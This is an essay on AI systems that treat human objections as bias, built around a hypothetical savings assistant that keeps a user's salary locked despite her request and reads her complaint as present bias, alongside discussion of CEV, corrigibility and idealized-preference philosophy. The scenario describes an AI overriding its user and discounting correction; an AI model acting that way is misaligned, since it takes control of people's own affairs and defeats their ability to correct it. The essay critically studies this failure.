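# When an AI treats human objections as bias: how idealized-preference targets and debiasing aims let complaints be dismissed

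## What it means to dismiss a complaint as bias

An AI system dismisses a complaint as bias when it gives a person's objection little or no weight because it attributes the objection to a flaw in that person's judgment. A complaint here means any objection, correction, refusal or stop order that a person addresses to the system. The problem is most serious in systems that aim for what people would want with full information, more time and fewer errors of reasoning, rather than what they say they want. Such a system needs an account of human error, but it can use that account to dismiss objections to its results, and some of those objections will be correct.

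Suppose an AI assistant manages the savings of a woman named Ana. Each payday it moves part of her salary into an account that she cannot draw on for five years without a penalty, because it estimates that she would want to save more if she thought carefully about her old age. In the third month, Ana writes that too much of her money is out of reach and that she wants it back. The assistant, which has records of her spending freely in the week after payday, classes her message as present bias and leaves the money where it is. Present bias is the tendency to overweight the near future. A person with this bias might take $100 today over $110 next month, yet wait the extra month if both dates were a year away.

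The assistant may be right, but Ana may also have lost a client, or have thought it through and decided she would rather live better now. Her message could read much the same in each case.

### From Ana's message to the assistant's refusal

The assistant's target is Ana's idealized preferences, meaning what she would want under stated better conditions. Extrapolation is the procedure that computes those preferences from her actual attitudes. This target is appealing because what people ask for often rests on a factual mistake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke or go by what he would want if he knew better. Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the same question with a simpler case, in which Fred wants a diamond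 but picks the wrong one of two boxes.

Reflective standards already have a modest place in deployed systems. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, accepts a user's reliance on the model where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". It also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and asks it to respect people's right to decide things within their own lives, which would seem to include what Ana does with her savings.

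The assistant cannot look up what Ana would want on reflection, so it has to infer it from what she says and does. Researchers call this value learning. As Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes it, the system observes the user, infers the user's preferences, then tries to make the world better according to them. In formal work, the inference often yields a reward function, which represents in numbers how much someone values things such as a secure old age or dinner out tonight.

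To infer a reward function from Ana's behaviour, the assistant needs a bias model, a set of assumptions about how her behaviour departs from what would serve her preferences. Suppose she spends half her salary in the first week of the month. The assistant can infer that she cares a lot about her dinners out and is doing what she wants. Or it can infer that she cares a lot about her old age and attribute the dinners to present bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the general point that either an extra term in the reward function or a bias in the person's planning can explain any particular behaviour.

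Ignoring human bias is also risky. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and optimise for them. A shopping app that had learned Ana's payday habits could make this mistake with her. They also conclude, from a model of a recommendation system, that an AI knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous than it knowing their values, because it lets the AI exploit people while giving them nothing of value in return. They would prefer an AI to learn values directly rather than infer them through biases.

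Christiano calls the bias model "the main affair". An AI that only predicted Ana accurately could imitate her but not do better than she does. To do better, it needs a rule for which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to throw out. Her complaint is also part of her behaviour, so the AI could throw it out under that rule.

Ana's complaint should lower the assistant's confidence to the extent that she is more likely to complain if its estimate of her values is wrong than if it is right. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. But the assistant can also explain the complaint with the persistent-bias hypothesis, under which its estimate is right and a lasting bias makes her object anyway. If her complaint is nearly as likely under this hypothesis as it would be if the estimate were wrong, the complaint will hardly change the assistant's confidence.

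So far Ana has lost nothing, because the assistant has only updated its probabilities or failed to update them. What happens to her money depends on what the assistant does next. It can keep the lock, ask her what happened, release half the money or release all of it. It defers to her if it releases the money because she told it to, while its own estimate still favours the lock.

Deference to a customer differs from corrigibility, which means accepting and assisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The word "regard" matters because it lets the creators decide what counts as a correction. If the AI had to cooperate only with interventions that it considered corrective itself, it could dismiss any intervention as a product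 of its creators' biases and never have to cooperate. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws a comparison with an employee who does not respond to criticism. The employer can still end the contract, whether or not the employee accepts the criticism.

Ana may not have even that protection. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a recent machine-learning paper, defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes "requested through designated channels", and a customer's message to her savings assistant might not be one of those channels. The assistant could accept every update from its developer and still keep her money locked. Askell and colleagues also treat the developer and the user differently. They want Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or stop, even if it disagrees, but they base a user's say over her own affairs on respect for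 her autonomy.

The assistant then stores the episode, and the label it uses will affect what it learns. If it records Ana's message as another instance of present bias, it will count its own label as evidence for the bias model that produced it, and it will be more confident in that model when she next writes. The lock also prevents the assistant from seeing what Ana would have done with the money, which might have corrected it. If she had paid an overdue bill, the assistant could have learned that the bill existed.

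### Two meanings of "error theory"

The assistant explains away Ana's message with an error theory of judgment, an account of why people judge wrongly on some matter. Philosophers use "error theory" in another sense. According to *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, John Mackie introduced the term to philosophy and applied it to his own view of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) defines a moral error theorist as someone who holds that moral judgments aim at the truth but systematically fail to reach it. On this view, someone who says that stealing is wrong ascribes to it a property that nothing has.

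That theory applies to everyone, including its defenders, because if it is true there is no moral fact for anyone to get right. The assistant's error theory is far more selective, because it presupposes that there is a fact about what Ana would want, that she has missed it and that the assistant has found it.

Mackie thought that his view needed "very solid support" because it went against common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he had to meet this requirement, but it would suit the assistant too. The case for it looks stronger when a machine contradicts a woman about her own wishes, because she knows a lot about her week that the machine doesn't.

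### When it is right to discount a complaint

People do make choices they later regret, and saving is a well-studied case. In *Saving regret and procrastination*, Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2023) found that about 58% of American survey respondents aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. An assistant that expected Ana to feel the same at seventy would have a rough base rate to support that prediction.

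The same research gives much less support to the assistant's diagnosis. Respondents with traits associated with procrastination reported regret about as often as respondents without them. Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan (2026), in *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore*, found much the same pattern across two countries. About half of the respondents aged 60 to 74 regretted not having saved more, but the regret was associated mainly with exposure to economic shocks, and indicators of procrastination explained little of it. Procrastination and present bias are closely related but not identical. So the assistant could be right that Ana will one day wish she had saved more and still be wrong about why she is complaining now, since an economic shock would also give her a reason to ask for her money.

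The findings only partly favour Ana. Rohwedder and colleagues report that Singapore's mandatory saving appears to soften the long-term financial impact of shocks. This supports locked savings as a policy, but it does not show whether a particular saver needs her money this month.

Commitments can also do harm. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment that offered a new instalment-savings account to randomly selected people on low incomes. Clients chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for default. The average effect on bank savings was large, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation in the paper is that the penalties were too low. An assistant convinced of its theory about Ana's weakness might take a default as a reason for a harsher lock, while a saver who had just paid the penalty might reasonably see it as a reason to end the commitment.

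I would not conclude from any of this that an assistant should take every complaint at face value.

How much the assistant can reasonably discount a complaint depends on how well it knows the person's errors. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about when an AI that learns a person's values will let that person switch it off, argues that human irrationality does little damage as long as the AI knows exactly how the human is irrational. On this view, the damage comes from a wrong model of the human, and nobody has an exact model of Ana.

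### When the discount becomes a failure

Dismissing a complaint as bias is unjustified when the explanation would have fitted any complaint. If Ana writes angrily, the assistant can blame impulse. If she writes calmly and attaches a budget, it can call the budget a rationalisation. It can also treat repeated messages as evidence that the bias is stubborn and silence as evidence that she has changed her mind. A more specific claim of bias could be tested. For instance, the assistant might claim that Ana asks for money in the week after payday and no longer wants it ten days later. That claim fits some messages but not others, such as one she sends late in the month with a garage bill attached.

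The problem is worse if nobody has tested the explanation independently of the disputed verdict. The assistant infers Ana's present bias from the fact that she saves less than it estimates she would want to. When she objects to the estimate, it defends the estimate by citing her present bias. Each claim is supported only by the other, and the assistant treats Ana's disagreement, which should cast doubt on the estimate, as evidence about Ana. A belief like this is self-sealing, meaning that its account of contrary evidence leaves that evidence little or no power to change it.

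Even then, the harm to Ana depends on whether the assistant acts on its model of her. The model could be insulting and untestable, but it would do her little damage if the assistant still opened the account when she asked. An assistant that controls the account and is willing to act on its model can hold her money for five years based on a theory she can't rebut.

An adviser on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a smaller example in the same comments. An AI is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream and doesn't change its mind when the person begs for chocolate, perhaps because it attributes the plea to a cognitive bias against admitting to plain tastes. The adviser argues that an AI that was still somewhat uncertain might have listened.

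### Three strengths of dismissal

In the mildest form of dismissal, the assistant gives the complaint less weight. Ana's message still lowers the assistant's confidence in the lock, but by less than if it treated her as a perfect judge of her own interests. People treat fallible witnesses much the same way, and enough testimony, or one good document, can still change the outcome.

In a stronger form of dismissal, the assistant gives the complaint no weight. It treats Ana as equally likely to send her message whether the assistant is right or wrong about her, so even a hundred such messages would not change its conclusion.

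In the strongest form of dismissal, the assistant treats the complaint as confirmation of bias. It predicts that a present-biased saver will resist at about this point, Ana resists, and it becomes more confident. This can be legitimate. If Ana had asked for the lock herself in January and warned that she would beg for the money when the summer sales began, a plea in the first week of the sales would support her forecast. But then a summer without a plea has to count against it. If the assistant becomes more confident whether or not she complains, its confidence no longer depends on her behavior.

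Ana cannot tell from a single refusal whether the assistant gives her complaints less weight, gives them no weight, or takes them as confirmation of her bias, because the money may stay locked in all three cases. The difference shows when she writes again and attaches the garage bill. If the assistant gives her complaints less weight, it should now be closer to releasing the money. If it gives them no weight, its position will be the same as in the third month. If it takes them as confirmation, her second message will have made it less willing to release the money.

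## Why idealized preferences weaken the actual objection

Ana's assistant can discount her message because it aims to satisfy her idealized preferences and treats what she says only as evidence of them. There are good reasons to build a system this way, which Yudkowsky (2004) introduces in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a story about two boxes.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his friend knows the diamond is in box B. The friend can tell Fred, open both boxes to show him, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The friend can even let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. But handing over box A without a word, just because Fred asked for it, hardly seems like help.

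Yudkowsky gives four explanations of what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and picked box A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

All of these explanations lead to the same box for Fred, but they can lead to different actions for Ana. At seventy she may well wish she had saved more, even if nothing she wants this month requires a locked account. An assistant that goes by her future regret would keep the account locked, while one that goes by what she wants now would unlock it.

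Fred is also easy to help because he would change his mind as soon as he looked in the box. Yudkowsky then considers a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise the people he could become.

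### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this extended sense his "volition", as distinct from his decision. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do on behalf of humankind. He presented it as unfinished and remarked that part of the essay had gone out of date within two days. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, reserves CEV for people who are already "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and advises against it for a first attempt.

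Yudkowsky listed the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) individually, and several of them each give an AI a separate reason to set aside what a person says. This makes CEV useful here, even though nobody proposed it for managing a savings account.

- "Knew more" replaces the person's false beliefs with true ones. This is the clause that gets Fred the diamond.
- "Thought faster" gives the person more time or more mental capacity. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler method.
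- "Were more the people we wished we were" removes motives that the person disowns. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.
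- "Had grown up farther together" has the AI model people as they would develop in one another's company, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.
- The extrapolation counts only where it "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open.
- It also counts only where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This differs from a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one among 60%.
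- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people's own views decide which of their desires should count. Such views are meta-preferences, preferences about one's own preferences and about how others should interpret or change them.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky adds three rough measures of how far to trust the result, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't.

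Distance is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to him as he is now. His actual decision is at distance zero. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

These measures mostly make the AI more cautious. If spread and muddle get too high, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. But muddle can also count against someone who objects, because in his account of coherence, muddled opposition loses strength. He would call Fred muddled if Fred refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B but was still indignant at finding box A empty.

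Ana could fit that description, since she wants her money now but would be upset to find herself poor at seventy. Most people who have paid into a pension could fit it too. An AI that treats this ordinary conflict as confusion will have a reason to discount almost any complaint about saving.

### How the objection becomes evidence

If the assistant's goal were to do what Ana currently wants with her money, her message would change what counts as success. Under an idealized target, success depends on what Ana would want on reflection, which her message doesn't change. The message is only evidence of what she would want, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the assistant models the relation between her messages and her idealized preferences.

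Arbital writes "want*" for what a person would want after extrapolation. When Ana says that she wants her money back, nothing follows about what she wants* without a premise connecting the two, and the assistant adds that premise.

Yudkowsky says that even "the whim of this present moment" counts for something in a person's volition, but that it may be outweighed by the reaction of a future self who would predictably shriek in horror, and the AI makes that prediction too.

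A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post about applying these ideas to one individual, describes a way to compute a person's volition. The AI accurately models how the person decides, separates their values from their beliefs about the world, and reruns the decision with its own beliefs in place of theirs. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the AI keeps his desire for water, corrects his belief, and concludes that he would leave the glass alone.

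That works because the AI knows more than the man about what is in the glass. With Ana, the substitution could destroy information. Suppose her car has broken down and she has to pay the garage by Friday, but the assistant doesn't know this. When it replaces her beliefs with its own, it constructs an Ana who has no bill to pay and is content to leave the money locked. It then takes the real Ana's message as a sign that she is badly informed, although she wrote it because she knew something the assistant didn't.

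Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so. Someone could give the name to a process that simulates replacing Fred with a potted plant and infers his wishes from how the leaves wave. Yudkowsky adds that Fred would object, and no doubt he would. But the procedure takes input only from the plant, so only someone still listening to Fred would notice the mistake.

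CEV also weighs a complaint against everyone else's volition. An AI might read one woman's volition perfectly and still act against it because the rest of humanity's was stronger. If someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky suggests that the objector may have missed some reason, her volition may differ from humanity's, she may be someone who finds fault with everything, or the extrapolation may be wrong.

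He calls arguing with one's own extrapolated volition silly, even "dangerous and harmful", because it would mean inventing arguments against a good answer. Yet he also says that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. People could keep disagreeing as much as they liked, but this would have little effect on what the AI did.

### "Genies ain't human"

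Yudkowsky would not let one person treat another this way, with some exceptions, such as parents and their children. He writes that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting.

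Yudkowsky then exempts the AI. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop talking back. He thinks letting Fred die by his own wish is hardly better than shooting him. He concludes that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," and thinks each needs its own precautions.

Yudkowsky bases the human rule on people's unreliability at extrapolation and their evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". An AI might be free of both faults, but someone would have to show that it was reliable about the matter in dispute. That is hard for a distant extrapolation, because nobody can meet the Ana who has spent ten years thinking about thrift and compare her with the prediction. A good record of guessing which restaurants she will like is little evidence that the prediction is right. Although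 an AI has no evolved urge to meddle, the company that built it may have its own reasons to prefer that customers leave their savings where they are.

The genie story also supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky draws. Fred is ordering the genie to do something that will kill him, and the genie can protect him by doing nothing. Ana is asking the assistant to stop something it is already doing to her, and getting her salary back would not kill her. Yudkowsky himself would give a "no" more weight than a "yes".

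The human rule does require that Fred has heard the argument, and Ana has not heard one. The assistant classed her message as present bias without telling her why the lock might be good for her. A human adviser would owe her that explanation, and her answer would then settle the matter.

Yudkowsky suspects that it would hurt people for a CEV to argue with them, or even to display its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He wants a CEV that "will shut up and help". He means this as respect for human independence, but it would also prevent people from hearing the CEV's argument and saying that they still disagree.

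Even if an AI did explain itself, it could use the distance measure to get around the person's reply. Suppose Ana listens to the whole case for the lock and rejects it. Her rejection shows that the extrapolation was not short, since at a short distance she would have agreed. The assistant can then reclassify it as a medium-distance extrapolation and carry on.

### Ideal advisers and their critics

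Philosophers considered what people would prefer if they were better informed long before anyone proposed building such preferences into an AI. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire this approach. Under Mill's test, one option does more for a person's well-being than another if she is fully acquainted with both and prefers it for its own sake, moral considerations aside.

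Philosophers including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed this into full-information accounts, which hold that a person's good is what she would want if she knew all about the world and what her possible lives would be like. Michael Smith defended a similar account of people's reasons for action. In many versions, the informed self has wishes about what the ordinary self should do, so philosophers also speak of ideal advisers.

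Like Yudkowsky, these philosophers start from wishes that rest on ignorance. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. But a theory of what is good for her does not entitle anyone to stop the wedding. Anyone stopping it on these grounds would have to know what her ideal adviser thinks, and Sobel reports a common complaint that nobody could know much about what such an idealized agent would want.

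*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* recounts a 1994 objection by Sobel, called "too many voices", that also casts doubt on the adviser herself. A person's outlook changes over her life, so her informed selves at different ages may disagree. A fully informed Ana of thirty might approve of dinners that a fully informed Ana of seventy would deplore. An assistant that appeals to Ana's idealized preferences has to choose between these selves.

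A commenter on Arbital discusses another of Sobel's objections, in which the adviser thinks the actual person's life is so much worse than her own that she recommends death. The commenter would prevent this by limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources.

It may be impossible for one adviser to know everything the theory requires. To compare a nun's life with a gambler's, she would need to know what each is like for the person living it. But someone who has fully taken on a nun's outlook may no longer be able to see what the gambler enjoys.

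In "Why Idealize?", David Enoch questions the motive for idealizing at all. As Sobel explains it, people charge a watch's batteries so that it shows the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Ana before asking what she wants if there is an independent fact about what is good for her. But on the theories Enoch criticizes, her desires make things good for her, so he asks why her actual desires aren't enough. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

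Sobel answers that information lets people understand what they are choosing. He compares informing them to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best, by cleansing her palate between flavours and varying the order. The testers can run the test double-blind, so they need not be steering her towards a flavour they have already decided is best. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* responds to Sobel's reply.

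Sobel's defence helps Ana's case. If informed desires deserve authority because they respond to what an option is like, then experience of the option should strengthen a complaint about it. By the third month Ana knows what living with the lock is like, while the assistant can only predict it. She still doesn't know what being seventy is like, and the assistant should tell her what it can about that, but the full-information view doesn't justify treating her report on the present as a defect.

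### How the procedure changes the answer

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that idealization gets some of its appeal from cases like Fred's. Carlsmith describes eight people who seem wrong about what they value, and finds a straightforward mistake about means in only one, a man who wants his puppy to be happy when the puppy is really an unconscious robot. Most of the others have conflicting attitudes. One woman wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes she didn't want this. Idealizers usually side with the wish, but Carlsmith points out that both are desires and asks why one should have priority.

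The result can also depend on what the idealized self experiences while becoming idealized. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows this might regard the book as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. "Full information" seems to require that he read it. Even if he eventually reads every book, his final values may depend on which he reads first.

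As an extreme case, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. This being wants a universe full of tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has understood something precious or gone badly wrong. If there is no truth about value apart from what the right procedure would produce, he has no independent truth to check its answer against.

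He considers three ways to choose the procedure. Someone can choose it without regard to the person's own attitudes, but then other people's values are likely to influence the choice. He asks, "What counts as an evaluative bias, if there is no independent evaluative truth?" Anyone who designs a debiasing system would have to answer that question. The choice could instead be based on the person's present views about how to reflect, but those views may conflict or be mistaken. Or her idealized self could choose, which is circular, since someone must first choose a procedure to produce that self.

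The circular version is also too easy to satisfy. Carlsmith notes that if he could brainwash someone into wanting only paperclips, he could probably get that person to describe the experience as seeing the light. If an idealized Ana thanked the assistant for the lock, her thanks would prove little, especially if the assistant had steered her reflection.

Carlsmith still finds idealized selves useful. He expects that hardly any plausible version of him would want to devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, and he takes such broad agreement as a reason to avoid both. But he treats these selves as advisers he may choose to follow, writing that "your counterfactual self does not bind you."

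An assistant could look for the same kind of agreement among reflective versions of Ana. Nearly all of them would presumably want her to have something to live on at seventy. They would be much less likely to agree on how much of this month's salary she should lock away for five years, and when they disagree, it makes sense for the assistant to ask her.

### Coercion in the name of the real self

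In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the historian of ideas and political philosopher Isaiah Berlin addressed a political form of this problem. He distinguished negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which concerns being one's own master. He pointed out that people had used the idea of positive liberty to control and repress individuals in the name of freedom.

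The argument begins with the idea that a person has a true or rational self and is free only when that self is in charge. Someone else can then claim to know what her true self wants, force her to do it, and say he has set her free. TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin's Two Concepts of Liberty* summarises the danger as positive freedom licensing coercion in the name of people's "true" or "rational" selves.

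The underlying ideal can be high-minded. *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, for whom a free man is one who has "realised his ideal of himself". Yudkowsky expresses much the same hope in his clause about the people we wished we were.

Berlin thought coercion was sometimes justified. In a 1962 television interview, which appears in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he gave two adequate reasons for controlling people: to protect the freedom of others, and to provide goods such as security, whether or not people wanted them. But he insisted that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". In the lecture, too, he says that greater justice or happiness may compensate for lost liberty, "but the loss remains".

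By this standard, an honest paternalist would tell Ana he was overriding her for the sake of her old age. He would know he was taking something from her and would need a good enough reason. An assistant that claims to be doing what she really wants doesn't count this as a loss. It will also need much less confidence in its prediction before it acts, since it doesn't treat the action as overriding her.

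Berlin's argument is persuasive partly because rulers have been wrong, or have lied, about people's true selves. It is harder to apply when the idealization is accurate. If someone hands Fred box B, Fred gets the diamond he wanted, and nobody has overruled any of his aims. Berlin says that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, which "experts or machines" can settle.

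But Ana's disagreement with her reflective self may be about ends. She may care more about this year's evenings with friends, and less about comfort at seventy, than she would after long thought. Yudkowsky wants to set up extrapolation so that the answer becomes "a question of simple fact" for the AI to estimate. Berlin wrote that people who put their faith in some world-changing event, such as the final triumph of reason, similarly believe that all moral and political problems could become technological ones. Even if the assistant correctly predicted what Ana would come to think, she would not think it yet.

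If Ana would agree to the savings lock after a short explanation, the assistant can explain it and doesn't need to force it on her. But if she would take ten years to agree, she would spend those years living under a rule she rejects. In setting out Mill's view, Berlin says that blocking every door before a man but one, however noble the prospect beyond it, wrongs "a being with a life of his own to live". A savings lock closes only one door, so the wrong is smaller, but the assistant still wrongs Ana even if it is right about what she would later think.

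An accurate idealization would also have to include Ana's wishes about being overruled. On reflection, she might want to save more and also want the decision to remain hers. Yudkowsky includes "our wish for freedom" among the wishes that CEV takes into account. If Ana's reflective self wanted the assistant to defer to her, an accurate assistant would do so, and Berlin would have no objection. But the assistant also has to estimate this wish, using the same model that led it to disregard her message.

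### The reply that people need correcting

Defenders of idealization can point to the risks of giving an AI the values people currently hold. Arbital asks what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, and imagines them telling it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. People today might prefer liberal democratic values, but they would probably want to adjust their definition after more discussion, and a superintelligence with a fixed goal could hold them to their first definition for a million years. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and expects that later generations will see some present practices as crimes.

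The same reply applies to everyday requests. If a guest asks for orange juice and the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, bringing it to him isn't kind, assuming he isn't trying to poison himself.

Defenders also have a reason for not letting objectors veto the result. Yudkowsky observes that the Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. However well the future goes, he says, something about it is "guaranteed" to horrify us. If he is right, as he may well be, people will be horrified whether the AI succeeds or fails, so we cannot tell from their horror alone which has happened.

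Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate the difficulty. They may reject a good future because it lacks glorious deaths if they inspect the output of their CEV before running it, but if they refuse on principle to look, an undetected fault may turn their world into paperclips. One proposed compromise is to let a single person inspect the output and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Yudkowsky had earlier called such a person a Last Judge, and thought programmers should be free to switch the AI off until they set it "irrevocably in motion".

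Arbital also outlines a check in which the AI extrapolates the volitions of the project's contributors and gives those volitions a vote. This adds more idealized people to the process without giving actual people any more say.

The defenders' reply is strongest against an all-powerful AI that permanently fixes today's opinions. It is weaker against one that follows people's actual wishes as they change, since the Greeks could have kept arguing and given it new instructions. Arbital answers that people left to themselves may not improve, and that in a thousand years they might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. That risk is real, but extrapolation does not remove it, because a simulated civilisation could make the same mistake.

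The examples of prejudice also differ from Ana's case in whose lives are at stake. A slaveholder who objects to abolition is claiming control over other people. Berlin accepted protecting the freedom of others as one reason for controlling people, and that reason is enough to refuse the slaveholder without working out what he would want on reflection. Ana is asking for her own salary, and an AI could give it back to her without granting the slaveholder's claim.

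## Where the model of human bias comes from

To work out what Ana would want on reflection, the assistant has to separate the choices that show what she values from her mistakes. The simplest approach is to assume that her only mistakes are random slips. Researchers have often assumed this in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. In a common version of the assumption, the probability that a person picks an option rises exponentially with its value, so serious slips are rare. If Ana's slips were random, they would tend to cancel out over enough paydays.

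But human errors are often systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats his errors as random is likely to infer that he wants to smoke, and more cigarettes will strengthen that inference. The program may predict his behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

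### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that accounts for false beliefs and temptation as well as tastes, and tested it on maps of people walking to lunch. On one map, Alice heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. On another, Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Present bias can explain both walks if Beth foresaw the temptation and Alice did not.

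The program models temptation by discounting a reward *d* steps away to 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so the person prefers to wait when both rewards are about a month away. Given a walk, the program then estimates how probable each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness is.

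In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's long route. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the walker preferred donuts, while the new program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same maps, 54% (±7 percentage points) also chose the cafe. People were almost evenly split, and nobody could check who was right because the walker was only a figure on a map. The researchers used human opinion as their standard and said that finding alternatives was a priority.

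Their other experiments are more relevant to Ana's case. People readily blamed temptation when they had seen the walker choose the cafe on earlier trips and knew that the walker had accurate information. Without that background, they favoured other explanations, such as that the walker didn't know about a closer donut shop or liked the farther one better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation. Temptation fits Alice's walk only if she likes the cafe more than donuts, but not much more.

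Ana's assistant has seen her spend freely after payday but has never seen her choose to lock her money away. It lacks the background that made temptation a good explanation for the walkers' behavior.

### One policy, many explanations

Evans and colleagues told their program which biases to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an AI can't work out someone's values and biases together without such help, even if it knows what the person would do in every situation.

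The model describes a person with three mathematical objects. The reward function *R* represents what she values, the policy π specifies what she does in each situation, and the planner *p* turns *R* into π. The planner therefore contains all of her reasoning, good and bad. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π. The AI knows π and has to find *p* and *R*.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. So although Ana has never bought a stamp, everything she does is compatible with the hypothesis that she cares only about collecting stamps and plans very badly.

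More plausible explanations can conflict too. Suppose the assistant can give Ana $100 today or lock it away for five years while it grows to $130. On one explanation, Ana reasons well, but a dollar in five years matters only 0.6 times as much to her as a dollar today, perhaps because she expects to earn more by then. The locked money is worth $78 to her, so she asks for the $100. On the other explanation, a dollar matters equally to her whenever she gets it, but present bias makes her count any delayed dollar at 0.6 of its value, so she again values the locked money at $78 and makes the same request.

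Her decision depends only on the product of how much she values later money and how much her planning discounts it. Since 0.6 × 1 equals 1 × 0.6, her message doesn't reveal whether she values later money less or discounts it because of present bias. The right action depends on which is true. If she values having the money now and reasons well, keeping the lock leaves her worse off by 22, but if she values saving and has present bias, releasing the money leaves her worse off by 30.

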